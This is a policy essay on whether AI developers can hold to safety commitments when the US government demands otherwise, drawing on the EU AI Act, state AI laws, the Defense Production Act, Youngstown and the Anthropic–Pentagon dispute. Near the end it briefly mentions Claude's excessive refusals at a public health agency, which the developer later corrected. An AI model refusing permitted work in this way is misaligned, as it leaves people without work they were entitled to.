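The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It mainly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers do not need a licence to release these models.

The European Commission can, however, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore owe €1.5 billion, which would be a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million penalty in California.

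Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A model made specially for a European defence ministry would probably fall outside the Act, but a developer selling a similar model to the public would still have to meet the Act's duties for the public version. Because of this exclusion, the Act doesn't help a developer resist a demand like the Pentagon's, even from a European ministry.

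The Act could matter if the US government ordered a developer to weaken a safeguard in a public model that it also sells in Europe. The developer could tell American officials that obeying would expose it to European fines. The officials might then let it keep the safeguard only in Europe, which would be a small concession for them.

American courts can also order a company to break foreign law. In a 1987 case about an aircraft crash, the Supreme Court said that a French law against handing over evidence did not remove an American court's power to demand it. Judges may weigh the foreign country's interests first, but a global company may obey the American government without waiting for a judge, as SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks suggests.

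| | Does it forbid releases? | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Government exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Framework, reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Lawful federal activity; conflicting federal contracts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only without a disclosure statement | Framework, reports | $3 million per repeat violation | Lawful federal activity |
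| Illinois's SB 315 | Only without a disclosure statement | Framework, reports, annual audit, whistleblower protection | $3 million per repeat violation | Lawful federal activity |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Exclusively military, defence or national security systems |

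### How federal law overrides a state floor

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can expressly displace state law. Courts can also find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

States have particular trouble regulating federal contractors. In 1956 the Supreme Court overturned Arkansas's conviction of a company that had started building at an air force base without a state licence. Federal officials had already decided that the company was qualified, and the Court thought the licence requirement would let Arkansas second-guess them. A developer supplying the Pentagon might make the same argument against New York's disclosure requirement, and the Pentagon could make it more forcefully if a state tried to forbid the supply of an unfiltered model.

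As with OpenAI's commitments to two states, the Supremacy Clause gives less help to a federal official who only applies pressure, because a threat to cancel a contract is not federal law. State safety minimums may therefore help developers resist informal demands, if they impose substantive requirements. California gave up much of that advantage by deferring to federal contracts.

#### Attempts to remove the state laws

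The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In a letter opposing another attempt that November, Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025) noted that the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the same month and issued an executive order in December (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The order directed agencies to challenge state laws, and the White House also pressed Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah (MultiState, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to find a conflict with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

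Congress could override the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would block states from regulating AI development for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's own rules for the most capable models closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois. Congress does not appear to have passed the draft.

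Replacing state minimums with a federal one could help a developer resist the president. The president can argue that federal law overrides SB 53, but he would have a much harder time arguing that he may ignore an act of Congress. The gain would be small if the federal act only required plans and reports, and the act would also prevent stricter state laws that might otherwise follow. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaces so much state law.

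#### The Defense Production Act's shield

The Defense Production Act weakens other laws more directly. Section 707, now 50 U.S.C. 4557, provides that nobody "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for anything that results from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

If the president ordered a developer to supply an unfiltered model and California's attorney general sued the developer for breaking its own framework, the developer could answer that it was obeying a federal order. The only penalty for that violation under SB 53 is a civil one, so the shield would probably remove the whole threat. In the earlier inequality, the shield removes the legal penalties from D, the loss that a device adds if the company complies with the order.

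It also makes obeying a doubtful order safer than resisting it. A company that refuses risks prosecution if the order turns out to be valid, while a company that complies has the shield either way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks a company in Anthropic's position would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. That may be good enough if the order changes a contract term, but if it demands model weights, the government might have its copy before the judge has considered the request.

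Courts have applied the Act's liability shield broadly. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because it had put military work first at officials' informal request. Eastern won damages at trial, but in 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and held that the Act could excuse such delays even without a formal order. An AI developer that broke a safety commitment at officials' informal request might try the same defence.

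The shield covers only damages and penalties, so a state might still ask a judge to forbid future conduct, although the Supremacy Clause would be an obstacle. The shield also does not bind European regulators. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for the cost of settling with veterans, because the Act gives companies a defence but does not entitle them to repayment. A developer that European regulators fined for obeying an American order would therefore probably have to pay the fine itself.

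### Truman and the steel mills

The strongest precedent for a legal minimum that a president cannot override is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union wanted higher wages, but the steel companies refused to pay them unless the government allowed higher prices. The union called a strike for 9 April. Hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

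Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea and that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief allowed him to seize the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and offered to abide by its decision, but Congress did not act.

He had other legal options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 provided a way to delay strikes by court order. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers considered it too slow and cumbersome. When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, it had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and rejected the idea.

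The companies sued. A trial judge ruled for them at the end of April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills while the Supreme Court heard the case. On 2 June the Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought that in such an emergency the president could keep steel production going until Congress had a chance to act.

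Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on the one that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in agreement with the result. Jackson described three situations:

- The president acts with Congress's permission, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can give him.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The two may share authority here, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and much depends on events.
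- The president acts against Congress's express or implied wishes. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson thought Truman was acting against Congress's wishes, because Congress had laid down other procedures for such cases and Truman had followed none of them.

Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers immediately went on strike and stayed out for 53 days. Truman asked Congress to authorise a seizure, and Congress refused.

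#### Why the precedent matters for AI

Truman sincerely believed, in wartime, that soldiers' lives depended on steel. The Court ruled against him without having to decide whether he was right about that, and he obeyed. If Congress made it illegal to remove certain safeguards against biological weapons, a president who ordered a developer to remove them would be in the same weak legal position. The developer would then have a ground for refusing that the executive could not take away by itself.

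Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, note that Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* in its complaint against the Pentagon's blacklisting. They think an order to remove safety controls from a model would raise the same question. But Congress has passed no law protecting such controls, so the president would not clearly be defying Congress by issuing that order.

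A president would be in a much better position if he used the Defense Production Act. Truman lost the steel seizure case partly because he had avoided the statutes available to him. A president who follows the Act can claim Congress's permission, and the developer then has to argue that the Act does not authorise the order. To withstand such an order, a federal safety minimum should therefore state that the Act does not authorise orders to breach it and that section 707 of the Act does not excuse obeying them.

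Congress can also change the law. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that President Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay violated an existing statute. Within four months Congress had passed a new law authorising commissions. A safety minimum set by Congress protects a developer from a president acting alone, but a president whose party controls both houses could have it repealed.

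The government would also argue that some choices belong to the president as commander in chief, even if Congress has legislated otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), after President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War. The argument would be stronger if the decision were about which targets an AI system may select in a war, and courts have seldom ruled on the limits of Congress's authority over such decisions.

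The government held the steel mills for 55 days while the courts decided the case, which was fast for litigation of this importance, and then returned them in much the same condition. Returning model weights would achieve nothing, because the government could keep a copy. A legal safety minimum would therefore have to prevent the transfer, so the developer would need to refuse at the start or get a court to suspend the order within hours.

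### Telephone companies and warrantless surveillance

A federal statute helps only if companies rely on it when officials ask them to break it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required the government to get a court order before intercepting Americans' communications for intelligence purposes. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without a court order. Several telephone companies helped after officials assured them in writing that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. Another telephone company, Qwest, reportedly refused a request for customers' call records because the government had not produced a warrant or other legal process.

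The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity if the government certified that they had received such assurances. The courts upheld the immunity, and the lawsuits failed.

In this case, a legal minimum set by Congress failed even though companies that broke it were liable for damages. The companies received a secret request just after a terrible attack, from officials who told them it was legal. Qwest's reported refusal shows that a company could rely on the law to say no. But a developer today might reasonably expect Congress to forgive it for helping in an emergency, which makes any statutory penalty a weaker deterrent.

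### Limits that Congress could set

Very little federal law governs how the military may use AI. US policy on autonomous weapons relies mainly on Pentagon guidance requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", not on a statute (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon can rewrite that guidance, and its deputy secretary can waive the required senior review of a weapon for urgent military need. The remaining rules often come from suppliers' contracts, an arrangement that Lawfare calls "regulation by contract".

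Congress has mostly required reports. The defence authorisation act for 2024 required the Pentagon to report any change to its policy on autonomous weapons within 30 days. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. It also states that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have cut off funding for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

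Limits on surveillance have fared no better. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Such purchases are one of the legal gaps that made people worry about the phrase "all lawful uses".

The dispute with Anthropic prompted new interest in writing safety minimums into law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) discusses proposals in Congress for safeguards on military AI, but none of them appears to have become law. Any that succeed will most likely be part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress usually passes in December. No statute directly addresses whether the government may make a developer retrain a model. Rozenshtein cites the law professor and former military appeals judge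 James Baker, who thinks Congress should have said so clearly in the Defense Production Act if it wanted companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make.

#### Rozenshtein's case for Congress

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts part of each side's argument. He argues that a company should be free to refuse work it finds objectionable and lose the business, but that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions the jet may fly. He asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a future president whose AI supplier refuses to support civil rights enforcement. That president would want to be able to replace the supplier.

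Rozenshtein's practical argument is that one company's refusal cannot constrain a government that can buy elsewhere, whereas a statute would apply to every supplier and survive a change of president. He also thinks that if Congress had already set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the government would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

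That last claim seems a little optimistic, since the Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say and might have objected to Congress's limits too. But officials who dislike a statute have to ask Congress to change it, and they cannot impose a deadline on Congress as they can on a supplier.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, or what companies must build into the systems they sell to the government. If a law only restricts the Pentagon, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether officials are obeying it, and the developer may never find out. People who suspect that an agency is watching them often cannot sue, because they cannot prove it. If the law instead forbids companies to supply a model without certain safeguards, the developer has its own legal duty and can cite it as soon as the government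 orders it to remove them.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive should need Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress would not have to predict every bad use, because the executive could not begin without permission. A president who went ahead anyway would face the same difficulty as Truman. But a friendly Congress might approve everything, perhaps in a single vote covering many systems.

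Congress could also do the opposite, for example by writing the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause into procurement law. Restrictions like Anthropic's would then conflict with a statute as well as Pentagon policy, and a president enforcing the clause would be acting with Congress's authorization.

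## What it costs a government to override a developer

Canaries, published orders and independent trustees usually cannot stop a lawful order, but they can expose the officials who give it to lawsuits, hostile press coverage, resignations or the loss of suppliers. These consequences protect a safety commitment only if officials expect them and care enough to change their plans.

### Audience costs

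Political scientists have mostly studied this kind of cost in disputes between countries. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty from the public at home that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

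The penalty makes public threats more believable, because a leader who doesn't intend to fight will hesitate to make a threat that would be embarrassing to withdraw. It can also trap a leader who would not have gone to war at the start but finds, after weeks of public threats, that backing down has become worse than fighting. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their leaders answer to voters.

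In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published survey experiments testing the idea. American adults read about an invented crisis in which one country invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had said he would stay out, and did. Others read that he had threatened to use the military to push the invaders out, but then sent no troops. In both versions the invader won and no American fought, so any difference in opinion came from the empty threat. About 33% of people disapproved of the president who said he would stay out, and about 49% disapproved of the one who made the threat. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

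Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders rarely make threats that leave them no way out. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises had found no threat that committed a leader who was not committed already. Leaders who want to retreat can claim that the opponent did something slightly different from what they had warned against, or that a small response, such as boycotting the Olympics, fulfilled the threat.
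- The public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether leaders did what they said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for an empty threat.
- People who worry about their country's honour do so whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't understand democratic threats in the way the theory requires.

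These findings don't necessarily contradict Tomz's. People may dislike an empty threat when a researcher presents it alone in a short story, but real leaders can make excuses for it, and their supporters can choose to believe them. Audience costs probably exist, but they rarely decide what a government does.

### What carries over to AI developers

In Fearon's model, an audience cost is the political penalty leaders suffer for abandoning a threat. The penalty a developer wants officials to face for carrying out a threat is, strictly speaking, not an audience cost, because voters who turn against an official for coercing a company are punishing an unpopular policy.

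Audience costs in the strict sense could even hurt the developer. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic became public within a day or so. If he had let the deadline pass without acting, he would have looked weak to every other supplier, so publicity may have made him less willing to drop the threat. But he had also left himself some of the room to maneuver that Snyder and Borghard describe, because he had threatened two penalties. He could impose the supply-chain-risk designation and not invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) without appearing to retreat.

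The theory fits the developer's side better. Once Amodei had refused in public, giving in the next day would have embarrassed him in front of employees and customers much more than a private concession in January would have. In the earlier inequality, his announcement increased D, the added loss from complying, and officials could see that it had.

The criticism most relevant to officials is that the public judges them more on the substance of a policy than on their consistency. Voters who want the military to have the best available AI may not mind how the military gets it. Voters who fear surveillance may object even if no company ever made a promise about it. If so, publicity helps a developer whose restriction is popular and easy to explain, but it would do much less for an obscure limit on cybersecurity tools.

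Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with a survey. They could tell some respondents that the government turned to a rival after a developer refused its terms, tell others that it forced the developer to comply, and compare how many in each group approved. No such experiment appears to exist.

### When an override is worth the trouble

The political burden of overriding a developer matters only relative to what the government stands to gain. Let V be the value to the government of the unrestricted model and A the value of its best alternative, which might be a rival's model or the same model with its restrictions. Let q be the chance that an override order stands up in court, and K the political and legal burden of issuing it, which the government bears even if it loses.

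A government that does nothing gets A. A government that issues an order gets V if the order stands and falls back on A if it doesn't, so it can expect qV + (1 − q)A − K. The order is therefore worth issuing when

q(V − A) > K.

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.6 and K is 15, all invented numbers. If a rival sells something nearly as good, with A at 80, the expected gain from overriding is 0.6 × (100 − 80) = 12, which is less than 15, so the government leaves the developer alone. If the best alternative is poor, with A at 20, the expected gain is 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48, which is more than 15, so the government overrides.

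Raising K changes the decision in some cases:

| Value of the best alternative | Expected gain from an order | K = 15 | K = 30 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | No override | No override | No override |
| 60 | 24 | Override | No override | No override |
| 20 | 48 | Override | Override | No override |

Rearranging the inequality shows that the government tolerates a refusal as long as V − A, the value it loses by settling for the alternative, is no more than K ÷ q. With K at 15 this limit is 25, and doubling K raises it to 50. A device that only raises K is therefore worth having, because it lets a developer withhold more before the government finds an order worthwhile. The device fails when the government badly wants the model and has no alternative, which is when a safety commitment may matter most.

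By the same calculation, a willing rival with a good substitute makes the government less likely to compel the developer, since it would gain little by doing so. The rival also makes the developer's refusal less effective, because the government can get most of what it wanted elsewhere. If A is 80, the developer keeps its promise but denies the government only a fifth of the value.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a government punishes one supplier to keep the others obedient, in which case the benefit extends well beyond one model. Officials can also act out of anger. If Judge Lin was right that the government blacklisted Anthropic to punish it for its public criticism, officials may not have compared the costs and benefits very carefully.

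### The Pentagon's alternatives to Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only model integrated into the military's classified systems, according to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. Instead of compelling Anthropic, the Pentagon could keep using Claude for several more months during the six-month phase-out and then switch to a rival's model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

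Rivals also came forward quickly. Just Security cites reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in the week of the ultimatum to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI's deal soon followed. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

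Google itself had once refused such work. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) recounts that in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract end and publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it removed in 2025. Other contractors carried on with Maven, so the military still got its software.

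Some of the replacements for Claude also come with conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in principles published in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound much like the restrictions the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The principles alone don't show why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI. Officials who had just lost one supplier may not have wanted to lose another, in which case Anthropic's refusal helped OpenAI get better terms. Or they may have accepted the limits because similar language in OpenAI's original deal mostly restated existing law.

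#### Refusing together

Before the deadline, Just Security urged the leading developers to reject the Pentagon's demand collectively. It argued that the small number of frontier models gives the companies leverage only if they act together.

A joint refusal would be more effective because the government could not go to a rival, but it would also make compulsion more attractive. In the example above, if the best alternative falls from 80 to 20, the expected gain from an order rises from 12 to 48, and the developers would have to more than triple K to stay safe. They might manage it, since a president would find it harder to justify orders against four companies than against one. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could also break antitrust law, giving the government another way to pressure them.

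### Who objected to the blacklisting

On 22 April outsiders filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, judging by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. One brief supporting the government followed the next day, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Anthropic's supporters included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, investors and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities. Engineers rarely defend a competitor in court, and a government that depends on such people might worry when they do, although OpenAI and Google continued to pursue defence work.

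TechNet and three other trade associations reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They said contractors that had used Claude to build products for the government did not know whether they would have to rebuild them. They also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. If the associations are right, part of K will reach the government years later as higher prices or fewer bidders, when the officials responsible may be gone. But many of their members depend on government contracts, so they seem unlikely to leave in large numbers.

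In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They argued that the Pentagon announced its conclusion and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing.

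Who objects probably matters more than how many do. Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, the best-known of the 17, all served Democratic presidents, so their disapproval does a Republican administration little political harm. Criticism from the right, which the administration also received, should do more. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, called the government's conduct a "retaliatory vendetta" that threatened the American economy. The libertarian Cato Institute joined another of the briefs. The administration does not appear to have lost any support it needed because of these objections.

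Briefs also provide little evidence about voters, and the theory of audience costs depends on voters. No poll appears to have established whether the public disapproved of the blacklisting, let alone whether anyone would change their vote because of it.

#### Anthropic's losses and its share sale

The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that no court has awarded Anthropic damages for the billions of dollars in business it says it lost. It also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a public offering.

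The losses could still be real, since Anthropic might have raised more without the dispute. But investors were willing to buy shares in a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted. Other developers with many private customers might conclude that they could survive a similar refusal. Anthropic's example would offer little reassurance to a small company that depends on defence contracts.

### Deterrence or protest

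The consequences of an override can deter officials only if officials expect them beforehand. Outsiders filed their briefs after the government had blacklisted Anthropic. Officials could easily have predicted a lawsuit and some bad publicity when they set the deadline, but they went ahead.

They have not changed their position since. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade using its software for battlefield management or weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions in Judge Lin's account. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, criticised the timing while the shares were falling, according to Freedom Bunker. He objected to the administration's messaging but did not defend Anthropic's restrictions.

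Officials have been more flexible about products they find hard to replace. In May Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The former officials cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as evidence that the government loses something by excluding Anthropic. When Michael was asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support, which leaves open other uses. The government seems to want Anthropic's products without withdrawing the designation.

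The best candidate for a case of deterrence is the government's not issuing an order under the Defense Production Act. Officials may have feared losing in court or alarming the rest of the industry. But Claude was still running and rivals were ready to replace it, so they had little reason to issue an order even if doing so carried no political risk. Without an account of their reasoning, it is unclear which consideration mattered more.

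The Clipper Chip is a clearer example of opposition changing a government's plans. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption device for telephones and other equipment, with a built-in way for federal agencies to obtain the keys. National Law Review recounts the campaign that technology companies and civil liberties groups organised against it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated a serious flaw in the design, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead. The campaigners had time to act because the government needed manufacturers and customers to adopt the chip. Blaze's discovery also made the chip less valuable, so political opposition was not the only reason the plan failed. Opponents have far less time to organise when an agency wants a contract clause deleted within days.

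#### The price of the next attempt

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may have made it easier for the government to use FASCSA to put similar pressure on other suppliers. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and favoured the government where the law was ambiguous because national security was at stake.

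The ruling concerned a blacklisting and did not decide whether a court would uphold an order to supply a model. But if it leads officials to expect courts to defer on such an order too, they will raise their estimate of q. In the example with a good substitute, raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the expected gain from 12 to 16, just above a cost of 15. A decision by the full court in Anthropic's favour would lower their estimate.

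### Should a developer be able to hold out?

Some people think these devices ought to fail. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the US government (O'Neill 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). O'Neill, its chief legal affairs officer, says that a company cannot build world-changing technology, sell it to the military, market itself as indispensable, and then decide when the country may use it in its own defence. AFPI believes these decisions belong to officials who are accountable under the Constitution, and that a supplier that claims a veto is a legitimate security concern.

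This argument is serious because Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's own warnings about AI strengthen it. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced models when it opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. If the technology is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, it is not obvious why a company that profits from it should have the final say.

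Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining a sale is not the same as governing. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation accepts that the government may refuse to buy from a company that won't meet its terms, but objects to the government punishing the company elsewhere for expressing an opinion. A supplier can claim a matching freedom to turn down a contract and explain why in public. Elected officials would still decide what the military does, but they would need a willing supplier. AFPI's argument supports the Pentagon's right to change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed, but it does less to justify blacklisting the company or ordering it to supply a product against its will.

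The reply to AFPI's objection works best when the customer can easily switch suppliers. A military that has built its planning around one model cannot replace it in a week, so the supplier's restriction works like a veto for a while. If the supplier refuses and no rival has a comparable model, the state cannot buy a substitute at any price. AFPI's objection is therefore strongest when a refusal would have the most effect.

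The objection that these devices are undemocratic also applies more to some than to others. Publishing an order gives voters and legislators information they need to hold officials to account, so it is hard to call undemocratic. Dividing a key among foreign custodians who may ignore American courts and Congress is much harder to defend. Most cases fall between these two, partly because "the government" in such disputes is usually the executive, and Congress has rarely said what it wants.

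OpenAI has taken a middle position. In its July principles, it said the role of companies like itself "is to help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. This position is easier to take for a company that already has the contract, but OpenAI does acknowledge that a developer's judgment should not be final.

#### Protecting the company's mistakes

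A device that protects a company's judgments will protect the bad ones too. For example, Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons may be too narrow. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief in which four organisations, supporting neither side, argued that the restriction overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI. If Anthropic had entrenched this restriction, critics like these would have found it harder to get a stricter one.

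A restriction can also be too broad. Anthropic and its partners could correct Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were free to change the model. If they had needed the consent of three foreign trustees, a public health agency might have waited months for a correction that nobody opposed.

The former national security officials argue, by contrast, that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. A developer that gives way whenever an official objects has made only a weak commitment, even if the official is sometimes right.

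A developer could reduce both dangers by promising to remove a safeguard at a government's request only if a statute requires it or a court orders it in a published decision. It could still correct its own mistakes through a slower public procedure, with notice and an outside review. Elected legislators and judges could then overrule the company, but an official making a private threat could not rely on its cooperation. The promise would be awkward in an emergency, when even a fast court might take days. It also would not stop a legislature that wanted the safeguard removed, although that might be appropriate in a democracy.
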